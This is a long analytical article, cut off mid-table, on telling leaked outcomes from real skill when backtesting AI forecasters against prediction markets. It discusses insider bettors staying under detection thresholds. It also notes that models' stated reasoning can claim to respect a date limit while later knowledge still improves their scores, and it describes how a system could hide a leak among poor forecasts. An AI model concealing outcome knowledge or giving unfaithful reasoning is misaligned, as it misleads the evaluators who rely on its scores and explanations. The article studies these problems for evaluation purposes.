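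An insider who knows the thresholds can stay below them. Someone who spends $2,400 at 10 cents gets 24,000 contracts and makes $21,600 if the event happens, without placing what the Anti-Corruption Data Collective calls a longshot bet. They can do it again an hour later, or divide the money among several wallets so that no single one keeps winning. The Collective's *Profiting from War* describes nine linked accounts that made over $2.4 million, almost entirely from bets on US military operations. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found the connections between them, which a screen that treats each wallet separately would miss.

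Most of these screens also work only after the event, because they use profits or win rates. While a contract is still trading, an observer can see that an account is new and has bet heavily on one side, but not whether it will win. *Whether Is Not When* grouped accounts trading on geopolitical events and found that a few large accounts earned most of the profit from getting dates right. But it also found that, after controlling for the current price, no group's trades helped predict whether an event would happen within days.

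### Bets that can warn the target

Other traders react to suspicious bets as they happen. Gillison reports that one Orca placed a bet on US military action hours before the June 2025 strikes on Iran, and that an automated account then copied it with $200,000 and a large trader with $100,000. The Collective found similar copying before the February 2026 strikes. Copying can push up a price that the insider tried not to move, which makes the information easier to see and the insider's next purchase more expensive.

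The Collective's main concern is that foreign armies can watch the same ledger. If Iran's armed forces had noticed the bets, they could have moved equipment or prepared their air defences, and US commanders who saw the price jump might have postponed the attack. An article in a US Army intelligence bulletin has already proposed using Polymarket odds as early warnings of security threats.

The market price can affect whether a raid happens, just as it can affect whether a regulator rescues a failing bank. A soldier who wants the contracts to pay out therefore has reason to buy only a modest amount, as late as possible, to keep the price low. This makes a price of 17 cents one hour before the deadline especially weak evidence, for military contracts, that nobody knows what is about to happen.

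## How outcome information reaches an AI system, and what the market argument assumes about it

When someone makes a suspicious bet on a military raid, investigators can ask where that person worked and whom they knew. An AI system in a backtest needs no inside source, because the outcome is already public by the time of the test. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the outcome can reach a forecast through the model's training data or its search tool. It can also leak through the choice of questions or through mistakes in the data that the tester supplies.

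### Training text written after the as-of date

A language model may have read about an outcome during training. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual US stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. The model got the direction right 75 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for always guessing the more common direction. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. For periods after its training cutoff, the correlation fell to 0.25, which is too low to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size.

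Some researchers tell the model to ignore what it knows about later events. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using nine models and questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Some questions resolved before every model's cutoff, and the rest resolved after every model's cutoff. The models scored better on the older questions, as one would expect if they remembered the answers. Telling them to use only knowledge from before January 2023 closed 48 percent of the gap.

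To check whether the later questions were harder, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions, all from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered those months, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September, scored 0.204. On questions that neither model could have seen, GPT-5.1 did slightly better (0.21 against 0.23), so DeepSeek's advantage probably came from its later cutoff.

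The models' written reasoning gave little sign of this. When told to reason step by step and to respect the 2023 limit, models trained specifically for reasoning kept to it in 98.8 percent of their explanations. They still did better on the older questions by 0.097, compared with 0.067 for the other models. An explanation that keeps to the limit is therefore poor evidence that the forecast used no later information.

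A developer's stated training cutoff may also be wrong by weeks or months. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o whose stated cutoff was October 2023. They asked it when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year, and it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. It may have guessed, since newspapers in October were already discussing a visit. Developers can also put later facts into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. Anthropic's prompt for a model with a cutoff of November 2024 reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025.

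### Search results that get past the date filter

Many backtested systems search the web with a filter meant to exclude pages from after the as-of date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked Google's filter on 393 resolved questions, collecting about 100 pages for each. For 71 percent of the questions, at least one page contained strong evidence about the outcome that dated from after the as-of date, and for 41 percent, at least one page gave the answer outright. DuckDuckGo's filter was worse, at 81 and 55 percent.

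Pages often change after their publication date. One question from November 2021 was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. Google's filter let through a missile database that first appeared in 2017 but included launches up to 2023. It also let through a 2016 article that contained nothing recent but had a link beside it to a story about a launch in December 2023. Another page gave its last update as 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

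A search result can reveal the outcome by omitting an event. For a question on whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, a search returned a CNN timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war, which implied that the answer was no.

El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect on 93 questions from 2025, using a model whose training had ended earlier. With leak-free pages, its Brier score was 0.242, barely better than answering 50 percent every time, which scores 0.25. With pages that strongly suggested or stated the outcome, the score improved to 0.108. The search had found the answer outright for all of these questions, so the average effect on an ordinary set of questions would be smaller.

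*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* separates leakage through search from leakage through training data. Its experiment includes 827 questions that resolved after the training cutoffs of all three models it tested. On these questions, leaked claims carried less than 1 percent of the weight in the models' stated reasons without search, and between 16.7 and 18.5 percent with date-filtered search.

Even if a filter removed every late page, the search engine would still rank old pages by what people now find important. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 and found the Wuhan Institute of Virology prominent in the results, although most of the world had no reason to care about it until the pandemic. A forecaster who saw those results could guess that something was going to happen there.

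Careful checking removes most pages that contain information from after their supposed date, but not all. In *LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent collected news items for each forecast, and two other agents checked them. An item stayed in only if both agreed that it was genuine and on when it became public. Specialists in fields such as finance and meteorology then audited 500 items and found that this cross-check cut the number containing later information from 43 (8.6 percent) to 8 (1.6 percent). Five of those eight were early by one day, which hardly matters in a forecast for the following week. The worst reported that the US government had approved certain chip sales to China 24 days before it issued the licences. *OracleProto* (2026) found a similar rate in its filtered search results, 137 in 10,000 (1.37 percent).

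These rates are for single items, and a forecast may draw on dozens. If each of 50 items had an independent 1.6 percent chance of containing a leak, 55 percent of forecasts would include at least one. Most leaks would be harmless, but a single one can decide a forecast. Tan and colleagues describe a question with a June as-of date about the first leader to leave office by the end of 2025. Without the cross-check, one article from September raised the model's forecast from 0 to 92 percent.

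### Questions that give away the answer

Whoever chooses the questions for a backtest already knows the outcomes, and the choice can reveal them. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a time traveller from 2035 who asks you to predict whether we will find alien life before 2040, and who will grade your answer. You should say yes, because if nobody had found it by 2035, the traveller couldn't yet know that the answer was no.

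Real questions can also reveal their answers. In 2021 it was reasonable to ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so if a tester in 2025 already has an answer, it must be no. A system that knows the date of the test can work this out without knowing anything about the queen's health. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one published dataset and 10 percent in another revealed their answers in this way. If 10 percent of a test's questions did so, a system that scored a perfect 0 on them and 0.20 on the rest would improve its average to 0.18. Testers can avoid the problem by using only questions for which they could have confirmed either answer by the time of the test.

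Questions that people write afterwards from news stories are worse, because news stories are mostly about things that happened. One dataset asks whether a body will turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this in October, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes. By one admittedly subjective estimate, over 90 percent of the questions in that dataset are too specific in this way.

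Paleka and colleagues also trained a small language model from 2021 to answer such questions without any news to read. It got up to 80 percent of the four-choice questions right, compared with 25 percent for guessing. On yes-or-no questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, the same method got only 55 and 59 percent right, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Questions that people asked before the event therefore seem to reveal much less about the outcome.

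### Mistakes in the test's own data

Many backtests match headlines to prices by date alone, which lets a system trade at the 4:00 p.m. closing price on earnings news from 4:05. Wang tested this with a simple rule of buying a share for one day after good earnings news and betting against it after bad news. With headlines matched by date, the rule earned 0.32 percent per trade. When Wang used publication times and traded at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.067 percent per trade. The difference came mainly from 178 headlines published after the close.

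Tests of programming ability can have the same fault. In one common type, an AI agent receives a real software project as it stood before somebody fixed a bug, and has to write the fix. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that some of the copies still contained the project's later history, including the fix. After researchers removed that history, none of the eight models tested scored higher, and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8 percentage points. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) notes that a model can benefit from this kind of leak without having memorized anything, because it can look up the solution during the test with an ordinary command. An early training cutoff therefore doesn't stop a model from using the leaked fix.

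### The trader's premises applied to an AI system

An AI system can thus get outcome information in several ways. Awad argues that a trader with this information would push the price to $0 or $1, but his premises mostly do not hold for an AI system.

| Premise | Trader from the future | AI system in a backtest | AI system trading live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares a timeline with the market | Yes, by assumption | No, the prices are already on record | Yes, but the outcome usually doesn't exist yet |
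| Prefers more wealth to less | Yes | Usually has no such goal | Has the goal its user sets |
| Can trade | Yes | No | Yes, within the user's limits |
| Nobody can cancel the trades | Yes, on a suitable exchange | Makes no trades | Depends on the exchange |

A backtested system is run on past market data, so nothing it does can change the recorded prices.

The premise about wealth is doubtful even for a system with something to trade. A model asked for a probability has no evident use for money. A developer can tell it to make a profit, but it may not pursue profit in the way economic theory predicts. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, put 15 language models in a simulated market for an asset worth 60 and rewarded them for predicting its price. Some kept the price near 60, while others produced bubbles in which it rose above 300. This is only indirect evidence,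 because guessing what other traders will do is much harder than accepting a guaranteed profit.

Wang's trading results are more relevant. Six models managed simulated share portfolios in 91 runs. Some runs were set in 2020 and 2022, years that all six models' training data may have covered. When asked directly, GPT-5.6 Luna could recall much of what happened to stocks in 2022, yet no run earned significantly more than its exposure to the market and to common investment styles would explain. Some runs hid the names and dates, and a year of returns is a small sample, so memory may have helped a little. But a trader who knew which stocks would rise and acted on that knowledge would have done far better.

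Most forecasting systems have no trading account. A system may give its forecast to one user who keeps it private, in which case the information doesn't affect the price. If the user does trade, how much the price moves depends on the user's money, patience and reasons for hiding the information, as it would with a tip from a friend.

It also doesn't matter whether the system has a reason to hide what it knows, because a system that never trades doesn't affect the price either way. If we think there is a 10 percent chance that such a system knows the outcome, our estimate should still be exactly 10 percent after we see that the price hasn't moved.

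### What the system could honestly have known

Awad doesn't need to know how a trader from the future learns the outcome. When a contract opens, nobody without outcome information could have good grounds for certainty about whether a strong earthquake will strike a particular place in a particular week. If several such contracts opened near $0 or $1 and those prices all turned out to be right, someone must have had outcome information, however they got it.

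This reasoning also applies to AI forecasts of equally unpredictable events. If a backtested system gave a 95 percent chance to ten such earthquakes, and all ten struck, we could infer a leak without knowing how the outcomes reached the system. But most test questions are about elections, interest rates and other things a good forecaster can partly predict. For these, we can't tell whether a confident forecast is suspicious until we know what information the system had.

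Suppose the as-of date is 1 March, a contract on an interest-rate cut in April trades at $0.30, and a system forecasts a 90 percent chance of a cut. The cut happens. The announcement may have been in the system's training data or search results, or somebody may have written the question from a news story about the cut. But the system could also have made the forecast without any information about the outcome. It may have used a February speech that most traders overlooked. Its training data may have run almost to the as-of date, which would legitimately give it better information about recent events. It may have copied a good human forecast from another site, as Paleka and colleagues suggest. Or it may have been overconfident and lucky.

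Before an earthquake, everyone faces the same limit on what they can honestly know, and anyone can work out that limit, but an AI system's limit depends on its training data, tools and test questions. A tester who doesn't know these can't tell from the score alone how good an honest forecast could have been.

### Letting AI systems trade

If the market test fails for AI systems only because they don't trade, we could give them accounts and watch what they buy. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing finished forecasting systems on live prediction markets, with profit as the goal, though they want to measure skill rather than detect knowledge of the outcome. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), six models traded real money on Kalshi for 57 days from January to March 2026, starting with $10,000 each according to *Beyond Forecasting* (2026). All six lost between 16.0 and 30.8 percent.

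Giving an AI system a trading account and an instruction to make money at least partly restores two of Awad's premises. On Polymarket, the trades are also hard to reverse and anyone can inspect them. Raven-Agent, the trading system that *Beyond Forecasting* describes, has a public profile there.

The user still sets the goal, though, and can restrict what the system does with its information. In September 2026 the investing app Public began letting its users' AI agents trade Kalshi contracts. The agent turns a request into fixed rules, the user approves them, and the agent can't trade outside them (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*). If it came across the result of an event that the rules don't cover, it couldn't trade on it. In Raven-Agent, separate software chooses and sizes the trades, and the language model can't override it.

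Such limits can make a system that is certain of the outcome trade like one that only mildly favors it. Suppose the software allows at most $500 on any contract, and every 100 contracts bought raise the price by 1 cent. A system that is certain can buy about 1,360 contracts and move the price from $0.30 to $0.44. Someone watching the account would see only that the system had bet the maximum, which it might also do if it thought the chance was 60 percent.

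A loss or a lack of trades is also weak evidence that a model lacks information about the outcome, because the choice of exchange can evidently affect results a great deal. The six models in *Prediction Arena* lost 22.6 percent on average on Kalshi but only 1.1 percent on Polymarket over the same period. In a separate three-day trial with simulated money, Gemini 3.1 Pro made no trades on Kalshi and gained 6 percent on Polymarket.

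A more basic difficulty is that live trading removes most of the leaks a tester is looking for. Before an event happens, there is no report of its outcome for a model to memorize or a search tool to find. A model that has memorized every stock price from 2022 still doesn't know what those stocks will do next week. Live trading is therefore a good test of forecasting skill, but a model's record in it can't show that its earlier backtest scores were free of leaked outcomes.

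Watching the account could still catch an agent using information that somebody already holds. Suppose an agent works for a statistics agency and can open the folder containing next week's inflation figure. If it bets heavily just before the announcement, the bet will look as suspicious as the same bet by an official.

A tester who wants to keep the backtest's leaks could have the system trade in a replay of past trading, as Wang did. The replay can charge more for large orders, but the other traders can't become suspicious, copy the system or withdraw their offers, because they made their decisions long ago. A profit in the replay therefore has the same possible explanations as a good forecast.

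## Using the market price as a yardstick for AI forecasts

A low Brier score in a backtest suggests a leak only if an honest forecaster could not have matched it, and the score alone doesn't show this because it depends on how hard the questions are. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models the bare text of Polymarket questions. On about 1,500 questions that resolved after June 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.183, while a constant forecast equal to the overall share of Yes outcomes scored 0.216. A score of 0.183 could be good or bad depending on the questions, since market prices scored 0.176 on one set discussed below and 0.077 on another. Comparing a system with the market price on the same questions accounts for their difficulty. If the price is right, it also sets a limit that an honest forecaster shouldn't be able to beat.

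### Why public information can't beat a correct price

Suppose that the price p is the true probability of an event given all public information. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let q be any forecast built from the same information. The forecast's error has two parts:

q − Y = (q − p) + (p − Y).

Squaring this gives (q − p)² + (p − Y)² + 2(q − p)(p − Y). The last term is zero on average, because public information fixes both q and p, and given that information Y is equal to p on average. Writing E for the average over many questions,

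E[(q − Y)²] = E[(p − Y)²] + E[(q − p)²].

The forecast's expected Brier score is therefore the price's expected score plus the average squared difference between the forecast and the price. If a contract is correctly priced at $0.30, the price scores 0.21 on average, a forecast of 0.40 scores 0.22, and a forecast of 0.50 scores 0.25. Either forecast can beat the price on a single question, but not on average. *The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014) proves more generally that extra information never worsens the expected score of the best possible forecast.

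If a system reliably beats the price, either it has information that the price doesn't reflect, or the price was not the right probability given public information. Knowledge of the outcome would explain the result, but so would a good private poll or careless trading.

### A system that knows one outcome in five

Suppose a backtest uses many contracts priced at $0.30, and 30 percent of them pay out. An AI system already knows the outcomes of one in five. It forecasts 0 or 1 on those contracts and copies the price on the rest. When it knows the outcome, its squared error is lower than the price's by 0.49 if the answer is Yes and by 0.09 if it is No, which averages 0.21. Its average gain over all contracts is therefore 0.2 × 0.21 = 0.042.

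The gain is zero on four questions in five and sometimes large on the fifth, so it varies a lot. Its standard deviation is

√(0.2 × (0.3 × 0.49² + 0.7 × 0.09²) − 0.042²) ≈ 0.117.

The standard error of the average gain over n questions is 0.117/√n, so a gain of 0.042 reaches two standard errors at about 32 questions. With that many questions, roughly half of all such tests would still fall below two standard errors by chance. Detecting this system in four out of five tests takes about 63 questions.

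Smaller advantages over the market price take many more questions to detect. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) calculate that a tester needs about 350 questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average gain of 0.02, and four times as many for a gain of 0.01. They assume that the forecasts typically differ from the price by 15 percentage points and that Yes and No are equally likely.

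If the right probability is r and the market price is p, an honest forecaster who reports r beats the price by (r − p)² on average. For that forecaster to do equally well, with a gain of 0.042, prices would have to be wrong by about 20 percentage points on a typical question, since 0.205² ≈ 0.042.

Poor forecasting can hide a leak. Suppose the same system forecasts 0.55, rather than copying the price, whenever it doesn't know the outcome. This adds 0.25² = 0.0625 to its expected squared error on four-fifths of the questions, or 0.05 averaged over all questions. Knowing the other outcomes reduces its error by less than that, so its average error would be 0.008 higher than the market's.

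The equation can still be used to detect this system, because it gives the amount by which a forecaster without outside information should lose to the price if prices are correct. For this system, that amount is 0.092, the average squared distance between its forecasts and the price. It lost by only 0.008, which is strong evidence that it had outside information. A system that often disagrees sharply with the price but ties with it is therefore as suspect as one that beats it.

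### The same model with live and later searches

In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) tested how leaked outcomes affect this comparison. They chose 150 questions from Kalshi and Polymarket that were open in September 2026. Every two days before each event, they recorded what four commercial search services returned. After the events, they gave the recorded pages to language models and asked for forecasts. The four main models had come out before the first questions opened, so none could have memorized the outcomes. By the time of the analysis, 144 questions had settled.

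For 60 of the settled questions, Tao and colleagues repeated some of the searches after the event, using each service's date filter to exclude later pages. Gemini 3.8 Flash then forecast from those results, and from the original live results.

| Forecaster | Search results | Questions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | None | 144 | 0.176 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Live, from Tavily | 144 | 0.208 |
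| GPT-5.6 Terra | Live, from Tavily | 144 | 0.217 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Live, from Tavily | 144 | 0.218 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Live, from Tavily | 144 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Live, from Tavily | 144 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Live, from Tavily | 60 | 0.224 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | After the event, from Serper | 60 | 0.194 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | After the event, from Tavily | 60 | 0.137 |
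| Gemini 3.8 Flash | After the event, from Exa | 60 | 0.080 |

No model beat the market with live evidence. (GPT-6.1 Sol came out only after the questions had resolved, but it scored 0.266 without search results, so it showed no sign of knowing the outcomes.) With filtered searches run after the event, Gemini scored 0.137 and 0.080, much better than the market's 0.176. An AI judge found that the filtered pages effectively stated the outcome for 60 percent of the questions with Tavily and 92 percent with Exa.

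The comparison is inexact because the market's score of 0.176 covers all 144 questions, not just the 60. But Gemini's live score was about the same on both sets, which suggests that the 60 were not much easier. If the market also scored about 0.176 on the 60, an honest forecaster could have matched Gemini's 0.080 only if prices were typically wrong by 31 percentage points. Errors that large are hard to believe for contracts that people were actively trading.

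A system can score worse than the market even when it has access to leaked outcomes, so failing to beat the price doesn't rule out a leak. With Serper, which returns Google's rankings, the filtered pages gave away the outcome for 43 percent of the questions, yet Gemini still scored worse than the market. If Gemini had been perfect on those questions and had scored 0.224 on the others, its average would have been 0.128. It evidently made only partial use of the leaked pages, perhaps because its instructions told it not to use knowledge of later events.

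### Prices from the same moment

Comparing an AI forecast with a market price is fair only if both come from the same moment. In ForecastGym, the opening prices scored 0.215 and the prices at the time of the last forecasts scored 0.176 (lower is better). GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.208, so it would have appeared to beat the market if compared with the opening prices, but only because it had more news to draw on.

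ForecastBench, a large public benchmark, has a milder version of this problem. Forecasters see a market price that is ten days old by the time their forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared that price with the price on the due date for 3,175 resolved questions. The older price scored 0.084 and the newer one 0.077 (lower is better), so ten days of news improved the score by 0.0076. ForecastBench uses the newer price, which is harder to beat, for its scoring.

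In Hindcast, Ye and colleagues choose a past moment for each of 216 resolved Polymarket contracts, let the model search only Reddit posts from before it, and take the market price at that same moment. For most contracts the moment is 31 January 2026, when their archive ends, and the median contract closed 23 days later. They score each forecast against the outcome with the Brier score and measure its absolute difference from the price, so a forecast of 0.50 at a price of $0.30 differs by 0.20.

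The gap between a forecast and the market price measures how much they disagree, but doesn't show which was right. If the price is 0.30, forecasts of 0.10 and 0.50 have the same gap. Of the nine open-weight models that Ye and colleagues tested, Qwen3-32B did best, with a Brier score of 0.179 when it could search. They don't report a Brier score for the market price, so the results don't show whether any model beat the market.

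Even with that score, a win over the market would be hard to interpret because of how Ye and colleagues chose the questions. About 83 percent of the resolved contracts had ended in No, so they picked a nearly equal number of Yes and No outcomes to keep a model from doing well by always answering No. This is sensible for comparing models with one another, but it makes the price an unreliable yardstick. Suppose 1,000 contracts trade at $0.30, and 300 of them pay out. If a tester keeps all 300 and only 300 of the other 700, half of the contracts in the test pay out. The price then scores 0.29, while a system that answers 50 percent every time scores a better 0.25 without knowing anything about the events.

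Ye and colleagues also kept only contracts for which the Reddit archive strongly supported the eventual outcome. This filter favors any system that reads Reddit, because it removed the contracts on which Reddit was misleading.

### When the price is wrong

Prediction-market prices are accurate on the whole. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, describes a study of about one million contracts and questions on four platforms. Events with a forecast probability of p percent happened about p percent of the time. Systematic errors appeared only in finer breakdowns of the data, but some were in important areas.

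But a price can pass this test without being the best forecast that public information allows. Suppose that, given public information, half the contracts priced at $0.30 have a 10 percent chance of paying out and the other half have a 50 percent chance. Overall, 30 percent pay out, so the price passes the test. An honest forecaster who can tell the two kinds apart gains 0.2² = 0.04 per question, almost the same as the 0.042 gained by the system that had seen a fifth of the outcomes.

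Prices can also differ between exchanges. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compared daily prices for the 2024 US presidential race and found an average Brier score of 0.166 on Polymarket and 0.185 on Kalshi. When the two prices differed, they couldn't both have been the true probability. A system that copied Polymarket would have beaten Kalshi by 0.019 using only public prices. One election isn't enough to show which exchange was better, and across 56 state and district contracts they scored almost the same (0.040 and 0.041).

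The price is least useful where hardly anyone trades. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared language models with prices on Manifold at each model's training cutoff. If nobody had bet by then, it used the market's starting probability, which reflects no trader's opinion and is 50 percent unless the market's creator changes it. If an event really has a 10 percent chance, a forecaster who says 10 percent beats a 50 percent starting price by an average of 0.16 in Brier score.

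On popular questions, the market price may reflect information that a search engine can't find. In ForecastGym, every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 first-week sales for one album, while the market gave a 99 percent chance of more than 50,000. The album sold 61,000. Tao and colleagues attribute such signals to sales tracking and similar data that the search services don't index. In *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow’s High Temperature*, Crosier (2026) found that Kalshi's prices beat the best single public forecast in six of seven US cities. After the first hour of trading, the market's typical error was already about 10 percent smaller.

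Even a well-informed price can have a bias that an honest system could learn to correct. On Polymarket's overpriced temperature contracts, for example, a system with no information about the day's weather would gain roughly 0.01 per question by lowering each forecast by 10 percentage points.

People can beat the price too. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by "superforecasters" (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments), compared their forecasts with Polymarket's from the day before the 2026 US Senate elections. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives the superforecasters a score of 0.086 over 16 races and Polymarket 0.101, where lower is better. These figures assume a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still undecided, but the superforecasters were ahead either way. Sixteen races on one night are a small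 sample, since a national swing can affect all of them. But nobody had seen the results when the forecasts were made, so the superforecasters can't have beaten the price because of a leak.

### Copying the price

A system that has seen every outcome but reports the market price scores exactly the same as the market on every question. Using its knowledge even slightly could reveal it. If the system moves each forecast one percentage point from $0.30 towards the true outcome, its average gain over the market is only about 0.008, but every move is in the right direction. A system that hadn't seen the outcomes and always moved down from a correct price of $0.30 would have less than a one in a thousand chance of being right 20 times in a row. The leak therefore stays undetected only if the system doesn't use what it has seen, or mixes it with enough bad forecasts to obscure the pattern.

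Many systems stay close to the market price simply because it is the best forecast they can find. Dominus found that one anonymous ForecastBench entry made 67 percent of its forecasts within half a percentage point of a market price. A leak of the outcomes could barely affect such a system's score except through the other third of its forecasts.

Weak forecasters also find it hard to do better than copying the market price. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models with and without the price and scores them on an index where higher is better and answering 50 percent every time scores 50. In Dominus's analysis, the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored 70.9.

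### AI forecasters against live markets

If AI systems without access to the outcome never beat the market, any clear win in a backtest would be suspicious. Live tests show how far that premise still holds, because there is no outcome to leak yet.

In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) asked four models with web search to forecast all 104 matches about a day before kick-off. They added up squared errors over win, draw and loss, so their scores run from 0 to 2 and aren't comparable with those above. The betting odds scored 0.4688, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.4705, Grok 0.4706, GPT-5.5 0.4729 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4828. Claude, Grok and GPT-5.5 were so close to the odds that the order means little. On the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the actual result, Claude and Grok did slightly better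 than the odds.

The models were probably so close because they largely agreed with the odds. Each model's probabilities had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 with the market's. Grok made a 10 percent return on its pretend bets, but so did betting $100 on the favorite in every match, because favorites won more often than their odds implied.

ForecastBench covers far more systems. Dominus tested 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions each. After correction for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the market price and none did significantly better. The calculation uses the price from the day the forecasts were due, which is newer and harder to beat than the price the forecasters were shown. Dominus mistakenly describes the comparison as being with the price they were shown.

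The strongest AI entry, from the company Cassi, beat that newer price by 0.022 on average, and the median superforecaster forecast beat it by 0.017. Dominus argues that these two results deserve more weight than the correction allows, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is less convincing for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, had singled it out for ranking above the superforecasters on the same benchmark's market questions.

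AI forecasters have caught up with skilled people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared the ten best bots on Metaculus with ten professional forecasters. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which was not statistically significant, down from a lead of 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) goes further, claiming that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on standard questions and that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialized systems.

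Some specialized systems also make money from the market. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports that the founder of one forecasting company said its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. This is consistent with the benchmark results, because a trader can skip contracts whose price looks right, while a benchmark scores the system on all of them. We are also more likely to hear from companies whose systems made money.

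The general-purpose models in ForecastGym lost money even when they traded only on larger disagreements with the market. Tao and colleagues simulated buying $1 of whichever side a model favored whenever its forecast differed from the price by more than five percentage points, then selling two days later. These trades lost between 11 and 14 cents per dollar because prices tended to move further away from the model's forecast. Among the exceptions was a case where review scores for one title appeared online and the models raised their forecasts sharply while the market's price stayed below $0.50. The models were right. A system without access to the outcome can therefore beat the price by reading a page before traders react to it.

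As AI systems get better at forecasting without leaks, beating the market becomes weaker evidence of a leak. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 percent of backtests have a serious leak, and that half of those clearly beat the market price. If only 1 percent of the other backtests beat it by that much, the probability that a winning backtest had a serious leak would be 93 percent. If 30 percent of them did, the probability would be 29 percent.

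How much an AI system beats the market by therefore matters more than whether it beats it. Cassi's live advantage of 0.022 is less than a quarter of the roughly 0.10 by which Gemini beat the market after reading Exa's leaked pages. A gain as large as Gemini's would still be suspicious today, but one of 0.02 may not be.

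## Why scores alone cannot separate a leak from skill

Testers usually check a backtest for leaks by comparing a system's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. If the system does much better on the earlier questions, they suspect that it remembered the answers.

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied this check to five AI trading agents built on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. The agents traded NASDAQ-100 stocks from April to September 2021 and again from July to December 2024. The market rose by about the same amount in both periods (13.79 and 13.35 percent), but each agent's total return was 50 to 72 percent lower in the second. Sharpe ratios, which measure return relative to risk, were 51 to 62 percent lower.

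Other evidence of memory was more direct. GPT-4o and two other models answered 2,000 questions about market events from January 2022 to June 2023 and averaged 85 to 93 percent, depending on the type of question. When the researchers altered the news, prices and other data they gave the agents, the agents still made the same prediction 69 to 82 percent of the time.

The quiz shows that the models had outcome information, but not how much of the agents' profit came from it. An agent that makes the same prediction when the news changes may be remembering the outcome, or it may give news little weight. The fall in returns could also have more than one cause, because by late 2024 GPT-4o's knowledge of the companies was about a year out of date.

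### Better scores near the cutoff

A model trained without any of the outcomes should still do better on questions from soon after its cutoff than on much later ones. If its training data end in December, they can include that month's polls, which help it predict an election in January much more than one the following autumn. Anyone comparing scores before and after the cutoff can easily mistake this legitimate advantage, recency, for a leak.

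Zhang and Stadie demonstrated this problem using questions whose outcomes the models couldn't have memorized. For each of five leading models, they took ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after the model's stated training cutoff and divided them into an earlier and a later half. They compared each model's Brier score with that of a crowd forecast recorded before the outcome. Relative to the crowd, four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. A tester who saw these gaps in an ordinary backtest would have suspected a leak in all four models.

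The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had a gap of only 0.017. But its cutoff was January 2026, so its questions covered less than five months. When Zhang and Stadie limited all five models to questions from that period, every gap was between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. The other models' larger gaps therefore seem to come from the longer periods their questions covered.

Zhang and Stadie also take this as evidence that the stated cutoffs are right, which is less convincing. GPT-5's stated cutoff is September 2024. If its training data actually ran to December 2024, it could have memorized some answers in the full test but none in the shorter one, which began in March 2026, and its gap would have shrunk in the same way.

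Scores can also drift over time in either direction. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) tested two GPT-5.6 models on datasets that span many years. Both models did worse on more recent material in one dataset and better in the other.

### What the scores leave open

Zhang and Stadie prove that scores and outcomes alone can't measure a leak, however many questions the tester uses. Their argument starts from an equation:

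observed loss = honest loss − leak.

The loss is the average Brier score, so lower is better. The honest loss is what the model would have scored using only information it was allowed to have, and the leak is how much outcome information reduced the loss. The proof assumes that the leak is never negative on average and that it is zero after the cutoff, which holds for a model with no search tool and no later training. The honest loss can change over time in any way.

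After the cutoff, the observed loss is the honest loss. Before the cutoff, the tester sees only the difference between two unknown numbers. Suppose a model scores 0.15 before its cutoff and 0.20 after it. All of these explanations fit:

| Honest score before the cutoff | Leak | What happened |
|---|---|---|
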